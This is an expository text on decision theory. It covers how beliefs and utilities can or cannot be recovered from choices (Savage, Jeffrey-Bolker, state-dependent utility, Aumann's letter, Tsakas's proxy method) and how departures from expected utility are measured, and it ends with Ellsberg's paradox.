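The value of an act is the rain-row entry for the prize it pays in the rain plus the dry-row entry for the prize it pays in dry weather. The rain row is 0.6 times the list (0, 0.5, 1), and the dry row is 0.4 times the same list. In the theorem, the list is the utility function and the multipliers are the agent's probabilities for rain and dry weather. The last axiom guarantees that such a list exists. If the dry row were 0, 0.3 and 0.4, then £40 would be as good as a 1/2 chance of £100 in the rain and a 3/4 chance in dry weather, and no single utility function would fit both rows.

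As with the purchases, the multipliers measure belief only if money matters as much to the agent in one state as in the other.

### Jeffrey and Bolker's family of answers

Savage's framework asks for preferences about some very odd acts. Since an act can attach any outcome to any state, one of them leaves the walker soaked by rain on a day when it doesn't rain. Jeffrey avoided this in *The Logic of Decision* (1965) by dropping the division into acts, states and outcomes. The agent simply ranks propositions by how welcome the news of their truth would be. The desirability of a proposition is the average over the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. If A and B can't both be true,

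des(A or B) = [P(A)·des(A) + P(B)·des(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

The theory has no need for tastes to stay the same across states, because "£100 and rain" and "£100 and no rain" are different propositions with desirabilities of their own. But uniqueness goes. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the representation theorem for this kind of theory, and it generally leaves a whole family of probability and utility pairs. Two members of such a family, for an agent hoping for a sunny weekend, might be:

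| News | Probability (first pair) | Desirability (first pair) | Probability (second pair) | Desirability (second pair) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | 0.25 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.67 |
| Cloud or sun | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.875 | 0.29 |
| Cloud | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Rain or sun | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Rain or cloud | 0.75 | −0.33 | 0.625 | −0.4 |
| Rain | 0.25 | −1 | 0.125 | −2 |

Both pairs give the same ranking of the news, but the agent thinks sun and rain are equally likely in the first pair and sun is three times as likely as rain in the second. The utilities also differ by more than scale and zero point. In the first pair, rain is as far below cloud as sun is above it, while in the second it is three times as far below cloud as sun is above it.

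We get the second pair from the first by multiplying each proposition's probability by 1 + k·des, with k = 0.5, and dividing its desirability by the same factor. This simple form requires the desirability of a certainty to be 0. Other values of k also work, as long as the factor stays positive for every proposition. If the agent's desirabilities had neither an upper nor a lower limit, only k = 0 would work and the probabilities would be unique, but such an agent would be unusual.

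To fix this, James Joyce adds a second kind of data, the agent's own judgments about which propositions are more likely. An agent that considers sun and rain equally likely can't have the second pair. Adding these judgments looks sensible, but it gives up the original aim of inferring beliefs from preferences alone.

### Does the agent believe what the theorem assigns?

Suppose an agent satisfies Savage's axioms perfectly and the theorem assigns 0.5 to rain. On one view, believing in rain to degree 0.5 is just having such preferences. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* calls this view constructivism, because it treats probabilities as constructed to describe a pattern in preferences. Realists hold that the probability represents a state of mind that helps cause the preferences and could in principle exist without them.

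Ramsey leaned towards constructivism in 1926, when he wrote that degree of belief has no precise meaning until someone specifies how to measure it, though he also described it as a cause of action. In his 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief*, he replaced his psychological reading of probability with a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximize expected utility. Constructivism is appealing because it replaces a vague feeling of confidence with a number that anyone can check against choices.

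The best-known objection builds on the point that incoherent probabilities can fit the same preferences under a different decision rule. Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, replaces each probability p with b = 9p + 1, so that degrees of belief run from 1 to 10. Rain and no rain each get 5.5, which adds up to 11, although a certainty gets only 10. The new rule sums b·u − u over the outcomes. The bet on £100 if it rains is then worth 5.5 × 1 − 1 = 4.5, and £40 for certain is worth 10 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 4.5. The agent is still indifferent between them, and all its other preferences stay the same too, because the new rule always gives nine times the expected utility.

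In 2007, Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek raised a different objection. They imagined a monk who has become indifferent between all outcomes. The monk can still think rain is likely, but has no preferences from which anyone could infer that belief.

In *Rejecting Representationalism*, Meacham and Weisberg point out that a cash machine can be represented as a tireless human bank teller without being one. Suppose Sherlock Holmes satisfies the axioms, then acquires Moriarty's beliefs and desires but keeps his old preferences. The theorem would assign Holmes the same probabilities as before. A constructivist will say that the story makes no sense, since new beliefs just are new preferences. Meacham and Weisberg reply with a dilemma. If the constructivist is making a factual claim about people, the evidence is against it, because people regularly violate the axioms and other theories predict their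 choices better. Restricting the claim to people who would satisfy the axioms protects it from this evidence but leaves no evidence for it. If the constructivist is only stipulating a meaning for "belief", it's unclear why anyone interested in ordinary belief should care. The stipulation also makes the advice to maximize expected utility empty, because anyone who has beliefs in the stipulated sense already does so.

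David Christensen replaces the definition with a norm. If an agent is more confident of rain than of snow, it ought to prefer a prize on rain to the same prize on snow. Christensen argued that, for an agent with suitable preferences, only probabilistic beliefs meet this requirement. Meacham and Weisberg show that this is false by applying the function 1/(1 − p) − 2 to probabilities p, which turns 0.5 into 0, 0.9 into 8, and certainty into infinity. The resulting values break every law of probability but keep propositions in the same order, so they still satisfy Christensen's norm, which concerns only order.

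Zynda proposes one response, that only the order is real. Beliefs would still have to meet some conditions, such as that a certainty is at least as likely as anything else. But the agent could think only that rain is more likely than snow, not that it is much more likely. Meacham and Weisberg consider that too great a loss, and they have a good argument based on how long people take to choose between bets rather than which they choose. Most people would not hesitate to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 rather than on George W. Bush being an alien, but they would take longer to choose between betting that Bush is an alien and betting that Dick Cheney is. The size of the gap in confidence seems to explain the difference in time, and an ordering doesn't include the size of gaps.

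A more promising defence is that many of the rivals are the same beliefs in a different notation. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* illustrates this with measurements of length. People normally add the lengths of two rods laid end to end, but they could instead record each rod as 10 to the power of its length and multiply. The numbers and the laws of physics would look different, but the rods would be unchanged. Zynda's degrees of belief are related to probabilities in the same way, since a fixed formula converts every number and a matching formula converts the decision rule. Hájek had objected that numbers like Zynda's are by definition not probabilities. That is true, but it doesn't follow that they describe a different state of mind.

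This answer deals with Zynda's example, but it doesn't make the theorem a guide to belief, because some rival descriptions of an agent can't be translated into the standard one. Consider the agent with a confidence of 0.3 in rain and 0.3 in dry weather. If it also has an attitude to risk that turns 0.3 into a weight of 0.5 when it chooses, with suitable adjustments for other events, it will accept and refuse the same bets as an ordinary expected utility maximizer with a probability of 0.5. The two agents still differ psychologically, because only the first has a separate attitude to risk. Other rival descriptions let the agent's utilities depend on the state of the world, and some of these reverse which of two events the agent thinks more probable.

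## Why choices alone do not separate belief from utility

Every agent that maximizes subjective expected utility has rival descriptions with state-dependent utilities, and they take only two lines of algebra to construct. Suppose the agent gives state s the probability μ_s and has the utility function u_s in that state. It values an act f, which yields the outcome f(s) in state s, at

Σ μ_s · u_s(f(s))

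Now take any other belief μ′ that gives every state a positive probability, and define new utilities

u′_s = (μ_s / μ′_s) · u_s

In each state, μ′_s · u′_s equals μ_s · u_s, because μ′_s cancels. Each act therefore has the same sum under both pairs, so an agent with μ′ and u′ makes the same choices as an agent with μ and u. Even an observer who knew the agent's preferences among all possible acts couldn't tell which pair the agent had. In the umbrella problem, a change in p could likewise be offset by a change in L. The same ambiguity arises when agents take long sequences of actions.

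Suppose an agent is indifferent to a bet that wins it £10 if it rains and loses it £10 if it doesn't, and that utility rises in proportion to money for sums this small. The agent may think rain is 50% likely and value a pound equally in both states. Or it may think rain is only 20% likely and value a pound four times as much when it rains, perhaps because it will need taxis. If a pound is worth 1 in both states under the 50% belief, then valuing it at 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 in rain and 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 in dry weather, a ratio of 4 to 1, gives every bet the same expected utility under the 20% belief. For example, a bet that wins £30 in rain and loses £20 in dry weather is worth 0.5 × 30 − 0.5 × 20 = 5 with the 50% belief, and 0.2 × 2.5 × 30 − 0.8 × 0.625 × 20 = 5 with the 20% belief.

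Beliefs of 1% or 99% would fit the choices too. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, concludes that the only thing choices establish about such an agent's beliefs is that it gives a probability above zero to any state in which it cares what an act pays. If it never cares what acts pay in a state, it may think the state impossible, or it may expect to have no use for money there.

*Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2025) shows that the standard laboratory method for measuring beliefs has the same flaw. Under a quadratic scoring rule, the experimenter asks for a probability and pays a fixed sum minus a penalty that grows with the square of the gap between the report and the outcome. A risk-neutral agent does best by reporting honestly only if money is worth the same to it in every state. The agent that thinks rain is 20% likely and values money four times as much in rain would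 report 50%, because a penalty on a rainy day hurts it four times as much as one on a dry day.

This matters to someone who wants to rely on the agent's opinion, though not to an observer who only wants to predict more bets of the same kind. Baccelli imagines asking a local expert who will win an election in a remote country. She expects a certain candidate to win, but thinks his victory would be such a disaster that no payoff could matter to her afterwards. She therefore won't bet on him, and anyone who reads her bets as forecasts will back the wrong candidate.

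### Savage's probability as a convention

This is consistent with Savage's theorem, which gives the agent a unique probability only because it requires utility to be the same in every state. Only one of the rival beliefs can be paired with such a utility function, and Savage took that belief to be the agent's own. His axioms guarantee that this belief exists, but not that it describes the agent better than the others.

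In 1990, Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed that the supposedly unique probability depends on which outcomes the observer treats as constant. In their example, which Baccelli summarises, a pound will be worth $2 if the government wins an election and $1 if it loses. An agent is indifferent between receiving $100 if the government wins and receiving $100 if it loses. An observer who keeps accounts in dollars treats $100 as the same outcome in both states, and concludes that the agent gives the government a probability of 1/2 of winning.

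Another observer, who keeps accounts in pounds, sees that the agent is indifferent between £50 if the government wins and £100 if it loses. This observer concludes that the agent thinks a win is twice as likely as a loss, with a probability of 2/3. If the agent's utility is proportional to money, its preferences satisfy Savage's axioms in both currencies. Each observer finds a utility function that is the same in every state, and each thinks the other has treated a prize whose value varies between states as constant. The agent's behaviour gives no reason to prefer one currency to the other.

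One response is to admit the convention and defend it. Karni and Schmeidler, in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, give axioms under which utility can vary with the event and more than one probability distribution fits the agent's choices. They then offer an economic reason for selecting one of these distributions as the agent's subjective probability. That may be a sensible definition for economists, but an observer can't use it to find out what the agent believes.

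### Aumann's letter

The field's standard example of this problem comes from *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (Aumann, 1987). A man's wife is gravely ill and must have an operation that will either cure her or kill her. An observer wants to learn from the man's bets how likely he thinks she is to survive, but how much he values money will depend on whether she does.

Baccelli calls him Mr Smith and works out four ways he might react. If his wife lives, his utility for £x is x. He gives the operation an even chance of success, except in the second row of the table, where he gives it a 2/3 chance.

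| If his wife dies, Mr Smith | Utility of £x in that case | What his bets suggest |
|---|---|---|
| becomes cautious | √x | Which event is likelier depends on the size of the prize |
| renounces wealth | −x | Her death is less likely than an impossible event |
| stops caring about anything | constant | Her death is impossible |
| enjoys everything half as much | x/2 | The operation has a 2/3 chance of success |

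The cautious and the ascetic Mr Smith both violate Savage's axioms, so the observer at least gets a warning. For example, the cautious one would rather bet on an event of probability 0.1 (say, that she lives and he wins a one-in-five draw) than on her death when the prize is £100, since 0.1 × 100 is more than 0.5 × √100. When the prize is £9, he prefers to bet on her death, because 0.1 × 9 is less than 0.5 × √9. But the men in the last two rows satisfy every axiom, and the observer infers a precise but wrong probability.

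Savage answered by describing the outcomes more fully. Mr Smith's prizes are then "£50 and she has recovered" and "£50 and she has died", which can reasonably have different utilities. But Savage's theorem then needs more odd acts, including one that delivers "£50 and she has recovered" in the state where she dies. Baccelli adds that the redescription rules out state-dependent utility, although insurance economists routinely assume that a person's health affects what money is worth to them. According to Tsakas, Savage conceded in the correspondence that the problem was serious, but was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

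Some decision theorists have since stopped trying to separate the two factors and work only with the products μ_s · u_s. Choices do identify these products, which are enough to predict many kinds of economic behaviour. But they wouldn't help Mrs Smith in Baccelli's story, who may decide whether to have the operation based on the opinion of her husband, a surgeon who knows the procedure.

### Asking about impossible choices

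If the observer could measure the utilities without involving the agent's beliefs, they could divide each product of probability and utility by the utility to find the probability. Edi Karni and David Schmeidler proposed measuring the utilities by asking the agent to compare imaginary lotteries whose prizes include the state itself, such as "£10 and rain". The lottery specifies the chance of rain, so the agent doesn't need to use its own beliefs about the weather.

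Suppose the agent that was indifferent to the even-odds bet ranks "£0 and rain" as the worst outcome, with utility 0, and "£10 and dry" as the best, with utility 1. Suppose it also judges "£10 and rain" to be as good as a 0.4 chance of the best outcome and a 0.6 chance of the worst, and "£0 and dry" to be as good as a 0.9 chance of the best and a 0.1 chance of the worst. Then £10 adds 0.4 to its utility in rain and 0.1 in dry weather. Because it was indifferent to the bet, 0.4p = 0.1(1 − p), where p is its probability of rain, so p = 0.2.

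The method also requires the agent's real and imaginary preferences about prizes within a single state to agree. If the agent prefers one gamble to another given rain when it actually bets, it must have the same preference when it only imagines the rain. When this holds, the method recovers the beliefs of the cautious, the ascetic and the downhearted Mr Smith. It doesn't recover the belief of the man who would stop caring about anything if his wife died, but it lets the observer distinguish him from a man who thinks his wife can't die, since the second man would still have preferences about money when asked to imagine her death.

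The weakness is that real choices cannot supply the required data. Nobody can offer an agent a choice between certain rain with £10 and a lottery in which the weather is probably wet but may be dry. The two options require different beliefs about the weather, and a real decision maker chooses with one set of beliefs at a time. Baccelli therefore calls these comparisons impossible choices. An earlier theorem by Karni, Schmeidler and Karl Vind uses what the agent would choose if it held some other given belief. These choices are merely counterfactual, but Baccelli reports that they don't suffice to identify beliefs uniquely. This is because the algebra at the start of this section applies just as well to choices under one imagined belief as to choices under the real one.

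### Agents that can change the odds

Jacques Drèze, who published the letters between Aumann and Savage, had been working on a different solution since 1961. His example is an archer who bets on whether he will hit a target. Ordinary betting methods fail because an archer who stands to win money by missing can miss on purpose. Drèze saw that this influence over the outcome could also help an observer separate the archer's beliefs from his utilities.

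Suppose the archer can aim at the target, with a 0.8 chance of hitting it, or to one side, with a 0.2 chance, and chooses whichever suits his bet. A rival description must multiply his probability of a hit by some number a and his probability of a miss by b, and divide the corresponding utilities by the same numbers. If he could only aim at the target, the only constraint would be 0.8a + 0.2b = 1, which has infinitely many solutions, such as a = 1.2 and b = 0.2. Because he can also aim to one side, a and b must also satisfy 0.2a + 0.8b = 1. The only solution to both equations is a = b = 1, so the rival description is the same as the original.

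Baccelli proves a general version for n states. The rescaling is unique if the agent can bring about n different probability distributions, none of which is a combination of the others. For example, the distributions (1/6, 1/3, 1/2), (1/8, 1/2, 3/8) and (1/12, 2/3, 1/4) over three states aren't enough, because the second is the average of the other two. Multiplying the probabilities of the three states by 2, 1 and 2/3 respectively gives (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6), which would fit the agent's choices equally well.

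The proof assumes that influencing the outcome doesn't itself lower the agent's utility, or lowers it by the same amount whatever the agent does. This is doubtful for an archer who finds careful shooting tiring. The proof also assumes that the utility of an outcome may depend on the state but not on the act that led to it. If it could depend on both, the observer could rescale each act separately, and choices would again fail to separate belief from utility. The method also doesn't work for events the agent can't affect, such as rain, most elections and anything that has already happened.

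### Agents that dislike ambiguity

In his 2015 paper, Baccelli held that state-dependent utility causes the same trouble whatever rule the agent follows. By 2019 he had changed his mind, because the archer's two equations can also arise for an agent with no influence on events. An agent might think the probability of rain is between 0.2 and 0.8 and value each bet by the least favourable probability in that range, a rule known as maxmin expected utility. It would then use 0.2 for a bet that pays in rain and 0.8 for a bet that pays in dry weather. No rival description exists, because it would again have to satisfy both 0.2a + 0.8b = 1 and 0.8a + 0.2b = 1, and the only solution is a = b = 1. Most other rules that depart from expected utility also amount to using different probabilities for different acts.

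Tsakas lists Lasse Mononen (2023) among the results that solve the problem in some cases outside expected utility, and Karni (2020) among those where it persists. Even where Baccelli's argument applies, it requires the assumption that utility doesn't depend on the act. The range from 0.2 to 0.8 that the observer finds may reflect how little the agent knows about the weather, how much it dislikes not knowing, or both. An agent with a single probability for rain supplies only one equation, so the method fails for the expected utility maximizers whose beliefs Savage set out to measure.

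### Responses to information

Jay Lu's 2019 method works for such agents, provided they make the same sort of decision many times with fresh information each time. Tsakas mentions hiring, loan approvals and medical advice as suitable cases. Imagine a doctor who treats patients after a test that comes back positive for 80% of those who are ill and 30% of those who aren't. If she treats exactly the patients who test positive, the observer can see from her choices how often that happens. Suppose it happens 40% of the time. If p is her probability that a new patient is ill, then

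0.8p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.4

and p = 0.2. Her views on the harm of treating healthy people, or of leaving ill ones untreated, don't enter the calculation.

This example assumes the test's error rates are known, although Lu can infer them from the choices when there are two suitably ordered signals. It also assumes the doctor expects positive results as often as they are observed, so it would give the wrong answer for a doctor who is mistaken about how common the illness is. Tsakas objects that the method needs many independent decisions, which an observer can't collect for a single event such as the next presidential election.

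### A proxy event

Tsakas reverses this calculation. In his method, the observer announces odds, which replace the frequency of the signal, and learns the rest by betting with the agent. In his version of Aumann's story, a man is paralysed by Guillain–Barré syndrome and may recover within a year. His wife is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. If she buys it, she loses $10,000 if he recovers and gains $90,000 if he doesn't, so an observer who assumed that she values money equally in both states would conclude that she gives recovery a probability of 0.9.

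Now suppose the husband enters a clinical trial, in which he has a 50% chance of getting a new drug and otherwise gets a placebo. The observer offers the wife bets on which one he got, with some that count only if he recovers and others that count only if he doesn't. In a bet that counts only if he recovers, she gets all the payments in the same state, so the special value of money in that state affects both sides equally and cancels. The bets show that she would put the chance that he got the drug at 0.8 if he recovered and at 0.4 if he stayed paralysed. Her overall probability for the drug is 0.5, so her probability x of recovery must satisfy

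0.8x + 0.4(1 − x) = 0.5

which gives x = 0.25. From this the observer can fill in all four combinations:

| | Recovers | Stays paralysed |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Placebo | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The trial has made her more hopeful, so 0.25 isn't the belief she started with. The observer can recover her initial belief from the placebo row, where nothing has happened to change her mind, by calculating 0.05/0.50 = 0.1. She thinks her husband has a 10% chance of recovery, although the insurance choice alone seemed to show 90%. Given her actual belief, the insurance choice implies that a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers. The example uses an extreme ratio to make the point, but a smaller one would still distort the estimate of her belief.

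Tsakas calls the trial a proxy and states four conditions for using one. First, once the wife knows whether her husband has recovered, she must not care which treatment he got. This would be false if the drug had unpleasant side effects. Second, some event must leave her original belief unchanged. Here that event is her husband getting the placebo, so he must not know about the trial, since the placebo might then make him feel better. Third, she must accept the announced 50% odds. Fourth, the proxy must be related to recovery, since otherwise both of her conditional answers would be 0.5 and any value of x would solve the equation. With more than two states, the proxy needs at least as many possible values as there are states. If the first condition holds, the observer can check the fourth from her bets, but the observer cannot check the first three.

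The answer is quite sensitive to the announced odds. If the wife privately thought the chance of the drug was 45%, the same bets would imply an original belief in recovery of about 0.05; if she thought it was 55%, they would imply about 0.17. This sensitivity increases as her two conditional answers get closer together.

A suitable clinical trial isn't always available, so Tsakas also explains how to make a proxy. The observer collects predictions from doctors and puts a green ball in an urn for each one who expects recovery and a red ball for each who doesn't, then adds equal numbers of green and red balls that represent no prediction. Someone draws a green ball. The observer tells the wife what share of the green balls represent real predictions, then asks how likely it is that the drawn ball does, once supposing that her husband recovers and once supposing that he doesn't. A meaningless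 ball gives her no reason to change her mind about his recovery, so it plays the role of the placebo. However, if she knew how many meaningless balls there were, the announced share could reveal how many doctors predicted recovery.

A similar method could be used with political partisans, who tend to overestimate their own candidate's chances when experimenters pay them for accuracy. Some of this apparent overconfidence may arise because money is worth more to them if their side wins. Experimenters could help separate this effect from real overconfidence by showing partisans a poll that may or may not be genuine and betting with them on whether it is. But the method requires people to reason carefully about states that haven't happened, and Tsakas acknowledges that people often find this hard and update their beliefs imperfectly.

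### Whether choices can ever be enough

Baccelli (2015) argues that if the agent cannot influence the events, every complete solution needs preferences that go beyond choices. For the men in the last two rows of the table, who satisfy Savage's axioms, this follows from the algebra. For those who violate the axioms, some theorists have tried to recover beliefs from choices by weakening the axioms. Baccelli responds with the example of an agent whose utility for money is x in one event, −x in another, √x in a third and −√x in a fourth. Its preferences in different states have so little in common that he knows of no weaker axioms that would let us recover its beliefs from them. He admits that this part of the argument is a conjecture, and his later work on ambiguity limits the whole claim to agents that maximize expected utility.

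The proxy method isn't a counterexample, even though the wife maximizes expected utility, she can't affect her husband's recovery, and the observer learns everything from bets that someone could really offer her. Those bets don't identify her belief by themselves. Even if she has no stake in the treatment, they are compatible with any value of x, provided that the relative value of money changes to match. The observer fixes x at 0.25 by assuming that she believes the announced 50%, which her choices can't confirm. If she were offered a straight bet on whether her husband got the drug, she would bet as if the chance were about 79%, because the drug makes recovery more likely and money is worth much more to her if he recovers. The observer has to decide that 79% isn't her real opinion.

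Baccelli is right that choices aren't enough, but the missing part can be an assumption, as it was for Savage, rather than a set of preferences about impossible choices. Tsakas compares his method to instrumental variables in econometrics, where a researcher who can't defend an assumption about one variable looks for another about which a similar assumption is believable. Few people would accept that the wife values money equally whether or not her husband recovers, but it is much easier to accept that, once he has recovered, she doesn't mind which pill he took.

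## Measuring how far choices depart from expected utility

Experimenters who offer people dozens of budgets rarely find anyone whose choices satisfy Savage's axioms exactly. Discarding every inconsistent record would leave almost nothing to fit, so observers usually measure how close the choices come to the theory. To do this, they have to decide what counts as an error, which could be wasting money, picking the wrong item from a menu, misjudging the odds or misreading a price. Indices based on different kinds of error can rank the same two agents in opposite orders.

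### Wasted money

Suppose dry weather and rain are equally likely tomorrow, and the agent knows this. At prices (1, 2) it buys the bundle (1, 2.5), which pays 1 dollar if tomorrow is dry and 2.5 if it rains. At prices (2, 1) it buys (2.5, 1). It spends 6 each time, though the other bundle would have cost 4.5. Each bundle is therefore strictly revealed preferred to the other, and no utility function in which more is better can fit both purchases.

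Afriat proposed the critical cost efficiency index in the early 1970s. It is the largest fraction by which the observer can multiply all the budgets without the choices contradicting one another. If the fraction is e, a purchase counts as revealed preferred to another bundle only if that bundle cost at most e times what the agent spent. In the example, the choices contradict one another when 6e is more than 4.5, so the index is 4.5/6 = 0.75.

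A utility function can only partially fit the choices of an agent with this score. Dziewulski and colleagues explain that the function must rank each purchase at least as high as any bundle costing up to 75% as much, but a bundle costing between 75% and 100% as much may be better. The error is the money the agent may have wasted, which here is up to a quarter of its budget. One possible reason, which Dziewulski has modeled formally, is that the agent can't tell similar bundles apart.

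The score also depends on the budgets. No pair of purchases on these two budget lines could score below 0.5, so 0.75 is only the midpoint of the possible range. If the budget lines never crossed, every agent would score 1.

*A Measure of Rationality and Welfare* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2015) describes several variants of the idea. Varian let the observer scale each budget by a different fraction, so that one bad purchase doesn't lower the score of all the others. In the example, shrinking only one budget to just under 75% is enough to remove the inconsistency. Houtman and Maks looked for the largest consistent part of the record, which here is one of the two purchases. Dembo showed in a job market paper that all three indices lack basic properties of statistical robustness and consistency, so an observer should be wary of treating them as estimates of an underlying degree of rationality.

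Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, measure how much money a trader could extract from the agent. In the example, the trader could buy (2.5, 1) for 4.5 at the first prices and sell it to the agent for 6 at the second, then buy (1, 2.5) for 4.5 at the second prices and sell it to the agent for 6 at the first. The money pump index is the trader's profit divided by the agent's spending, which is 3/12, or 0.25. In a panel of household food purchases, they found many violations of the axioms, but most had a small index, and they could not reject the hypothesis that the consumers were rational and the data contained errors.

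A long record can contain millions of cycles, each with its own index. The largest and smallest indices are quick to compute, but the mean and median are not.

A trader can sometimes profit from a consistent agent too. The agent in an earlier example bought (1, 3) at prices (1, 2) and (6, 4) at prices (2, 1), which satisfies the generalized axiom. The same trading scheme would cost the trader 14 + 5 = 19 and bring in 7 + 16 = 23. This profit rules out only a narrower kind of utility maximizer, one that values each bundle at a fixed sum of money and subtracts the price. The profit would show a violation of the generalized axiom only if the agent could also have afforded the next bundle in the cycle each time. *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of money pump, which characterize two kinds of utility maximization.

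### Wrong picks from a menu

Apesteguia and Ballester's swaps index needs no prices. For each possible ranking of the options, the observer counts how many available options rank above the one the agent chose, and averages this count over all the choices. The index is the lowest of these averages.

An agent chooses lunch on twelve days. On ten of them the menu is soup, salad and pie, and the agent takes soup nine times and pie once. On the other two days there is no soup, and it takes salad rather than pie. If its ranking is soup, salad, pie, its only mistake is taking pie when two better options were available, which counts for 2. If its ranking is soup, pie, salad, that choice counts for 1, but the two days without soup also count for 1 each, so the total is 3. No other ranking gives a lower total than the first, so the index is 2/12, or about 0.17.

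This index treats an error as a wrong pick, which is more serious when the agent passed over a larger number of better options. It also gives the observer a best-fitting ranking, which the efficiency index doesn't. But it doesn't apply directly to purchases, because a budget line contains infinitely many bundles and the observer can't simply count the better ones.

### Beliefs that shift between purchases

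Echenique, Imai and Saito argue that shrinking budgets is the wrong way to measure departures from expected utility, because it leaves the slopes of the budget lines unchanged. The purchases of (1, 3) and (6, 4) have an efficiency index of 1, although no single belief and concave utility function can explain them. Their alternative is to keep the budgets fixed and measure how much the agent's beliefs would have to change from one purchase to the next.

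Let μ_s be the true probability of state s, and let μ_s^k be the probability the agent uses for purchase k. The observer requires that, for every purchase and every two states s and t,

1/(1 + e) ≤ (μ_s^k / μ_t^k) / (μ_s / μ_t) ≤ 1 + e

The measure e\* is the smallest e for which beliefs within these limits, together with one concave utility function, explain all the recorded choices. An e\* of 0 means the choices fit expected utility exactly.

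For the purchases of (1, 2.5) and (2.5, 1), e\* is 1. The first purchase, like the purchase of (1, 3) at the same prices, makes sense only if the agent thought rain was at least twice as likely as dry weather. The true odds are even, so 1 + e must be at least 2. The second purchase requires an equally large error in the other direction.

An e of 1 is also enough. Suppose utility is linear and the agent's odds of dry weather to rain are 1:2 for the first purchase and 2:1 for the second. At prices (1, 2), a dollar spent on either payment adds the same expected utility, so every bundle on the budget line is optimal, including (1, 2.5). For the same reason, (2.5, 1) is optimal at prices (2, 1).

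The observer could attribute the departure to utilities or prices instead of beliefs. At a best bundle, the last dollar spent on each payment adds the same expected utility. Doubling the odds the agent assigns to rain changes that balance exactly as doubling the utility of money in rain or halving the price of the rain payment would. Echenique and colleagues prove that if perturbing any one of beliefs, utilities or prices by at most e can rationalize a record, then so can perturbing either of the others by at most e. If the agent has its own unknown odds, the observer compares its beliefs on different occasions with one another instead of with the true odds, and the three kinds of perturbation are still equivalent.

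The measure gives the size of the error but not its source. The agent in the example may have misjudged the odds by a factor of two, first in one direction and then in the other. It may instead have known the odds but wanted money twice as much in rain on the first occasion and twice as much in dry weather on the second. Or it may have misread both pairs of prices as equal.

The efficiency index and e\* can disagree sharply:

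| Purchases | Efficiency index | e\* with even odds |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2.5) at (1, 2) and (2.5, 1) at (2, 1) | 0.75 | 1 |
| (1, 3) at (1, 2) and (6, 4) at (2, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (3, 3.01) at (1, 4) and (3.01, 3) at (4, 1) | 0.998 | 3 |

The agent in the last row wastes only 3 cents out of about 15 dollars each time. It may be so averse to risk that it tries to buy equal amounts of both payments and misses slightly. But it buys more of the payment that costs four times as much as the other, and expected utility with a concave utility function can explain that only if the agent's odds are wrong by a factor of four. The measure depends on how wrong the odds would have to be, not on how much money the mistake wastes. Echenique and colleagues acknowledge that other models of error might reconcile such choices with expected utility, but they consider it a strength that they fixed the permitted errors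 in advance, since a general enough model of error could explain anything.

Another approach still measures wasted money but puts more restrictions on the utility function. One bundle stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of exceeding any given sum, and a better chance for some sums. A sensible agent should never prefer the dominated bundle. In the second row of the table, the agent paid 7 for (1, 3) when (3, 1) would have given it the same chances of the same payments for 5. If the observer requires a utility function that respects dominance, the agent's efficiency index falls from 1 to 5/7, or about 0.71. Requiring expected utility can lower the index further but cannot raise it. Polisson, Quah and Renou showed in 2020 how to compute the index for expected utility without assuming that the agent dislikes risk.

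### Three experiments with known odds

Echenique and colleagues applied e\* to three large surveys, one Dutch and two American. Every subject divided money between two accounts on 25 different budget lines, knowing that each account had an even chance of being the one that paid out. Five subjects fitted expected utility exactly. The other 3,719 had these scores:

| Experiment | Mean e\* | Median e\* |
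|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues, 2014 (Netherlands) | 3.03 | 2.73 |
| Carvalho, Meier and Wang, 2016 (United States) | 2.49 | 2.53 |
| Carvalho and Silverman, 2019 (United States) | 2.49 | 2.09 |

A score of 2.5 means that for at least one purchase, the subject would have had to treat an even chance as odds of about 3.5 to 1, or a probability of 0.78. That is a large error for someone who has just been told the odds. But the measure depends on the worst purchase in the record, and its possible range depends on the prices. In the 2016 experiment, 172 subjects had the same score, 3.5925, which came from a single budget line on which one account was about 4.6 times as expensive as the other. The general pattern of results held when Echenique and colleagues dropped each subject's one or two worst choices, or averaged the errors instead of taking the largest.

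Subjects who looked perfectly rational on the efficiency index could be far from expected utility. Among those with an index of 1, e\* varied as much as it did in the whole sample. Many of them had at some point put more money into the more expensive account, which no expected utility maximizer would do when the chances are even. The two measures were only weakly related, with correlations between −0.11 and −0.35. (The sign is negative because a consistent subject has a high efficiency index and a low e\*.)

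Subjects with a low e\* tended to buy less of whatever had become more expensive, but the efficiency index was not clearly related to this tendency. Younger subjects and those with jobs had a lower e\* on average in all three experiments. In the surveys that included tests of cognitive ability, subjects who did better on them also had a lower e\* on average.

To decide whether a score is large enough to reject expected utility, the observer must judge how large ordinary errors are. Echenique and colleagues assumed that subjects misperceive prices, and allowed only as much misperception as a person could plausibly fail to notice given how much the prices varied. Under the assumptions least favourable to expected utility, their test rejected it for at most 30%, 11% and 21% of subjects in the three experiments. These rates are low considering how high the scores are, and they change a lot with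 the assumed amount of misperception. They also don't show that subjects misperceived prices, because by the equivalence theorem, shifting beliefs would have fitted the same choices equally well.

### Ellsberg's paradox

Some departures from expected utility are too systematic to be random mistakes. In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather win a prize if the ball drawn is red than if it is black. But they would also rather win if it is black or yellow than if it is red or yellow. The first preference implies that red is more likely than black, and the second implies the opposite, so no single probability of drawing black fits both. The choices also violate Savage's sure-thing principle, because the two pairs of bets differ only in what they pay if the ball is yellow.

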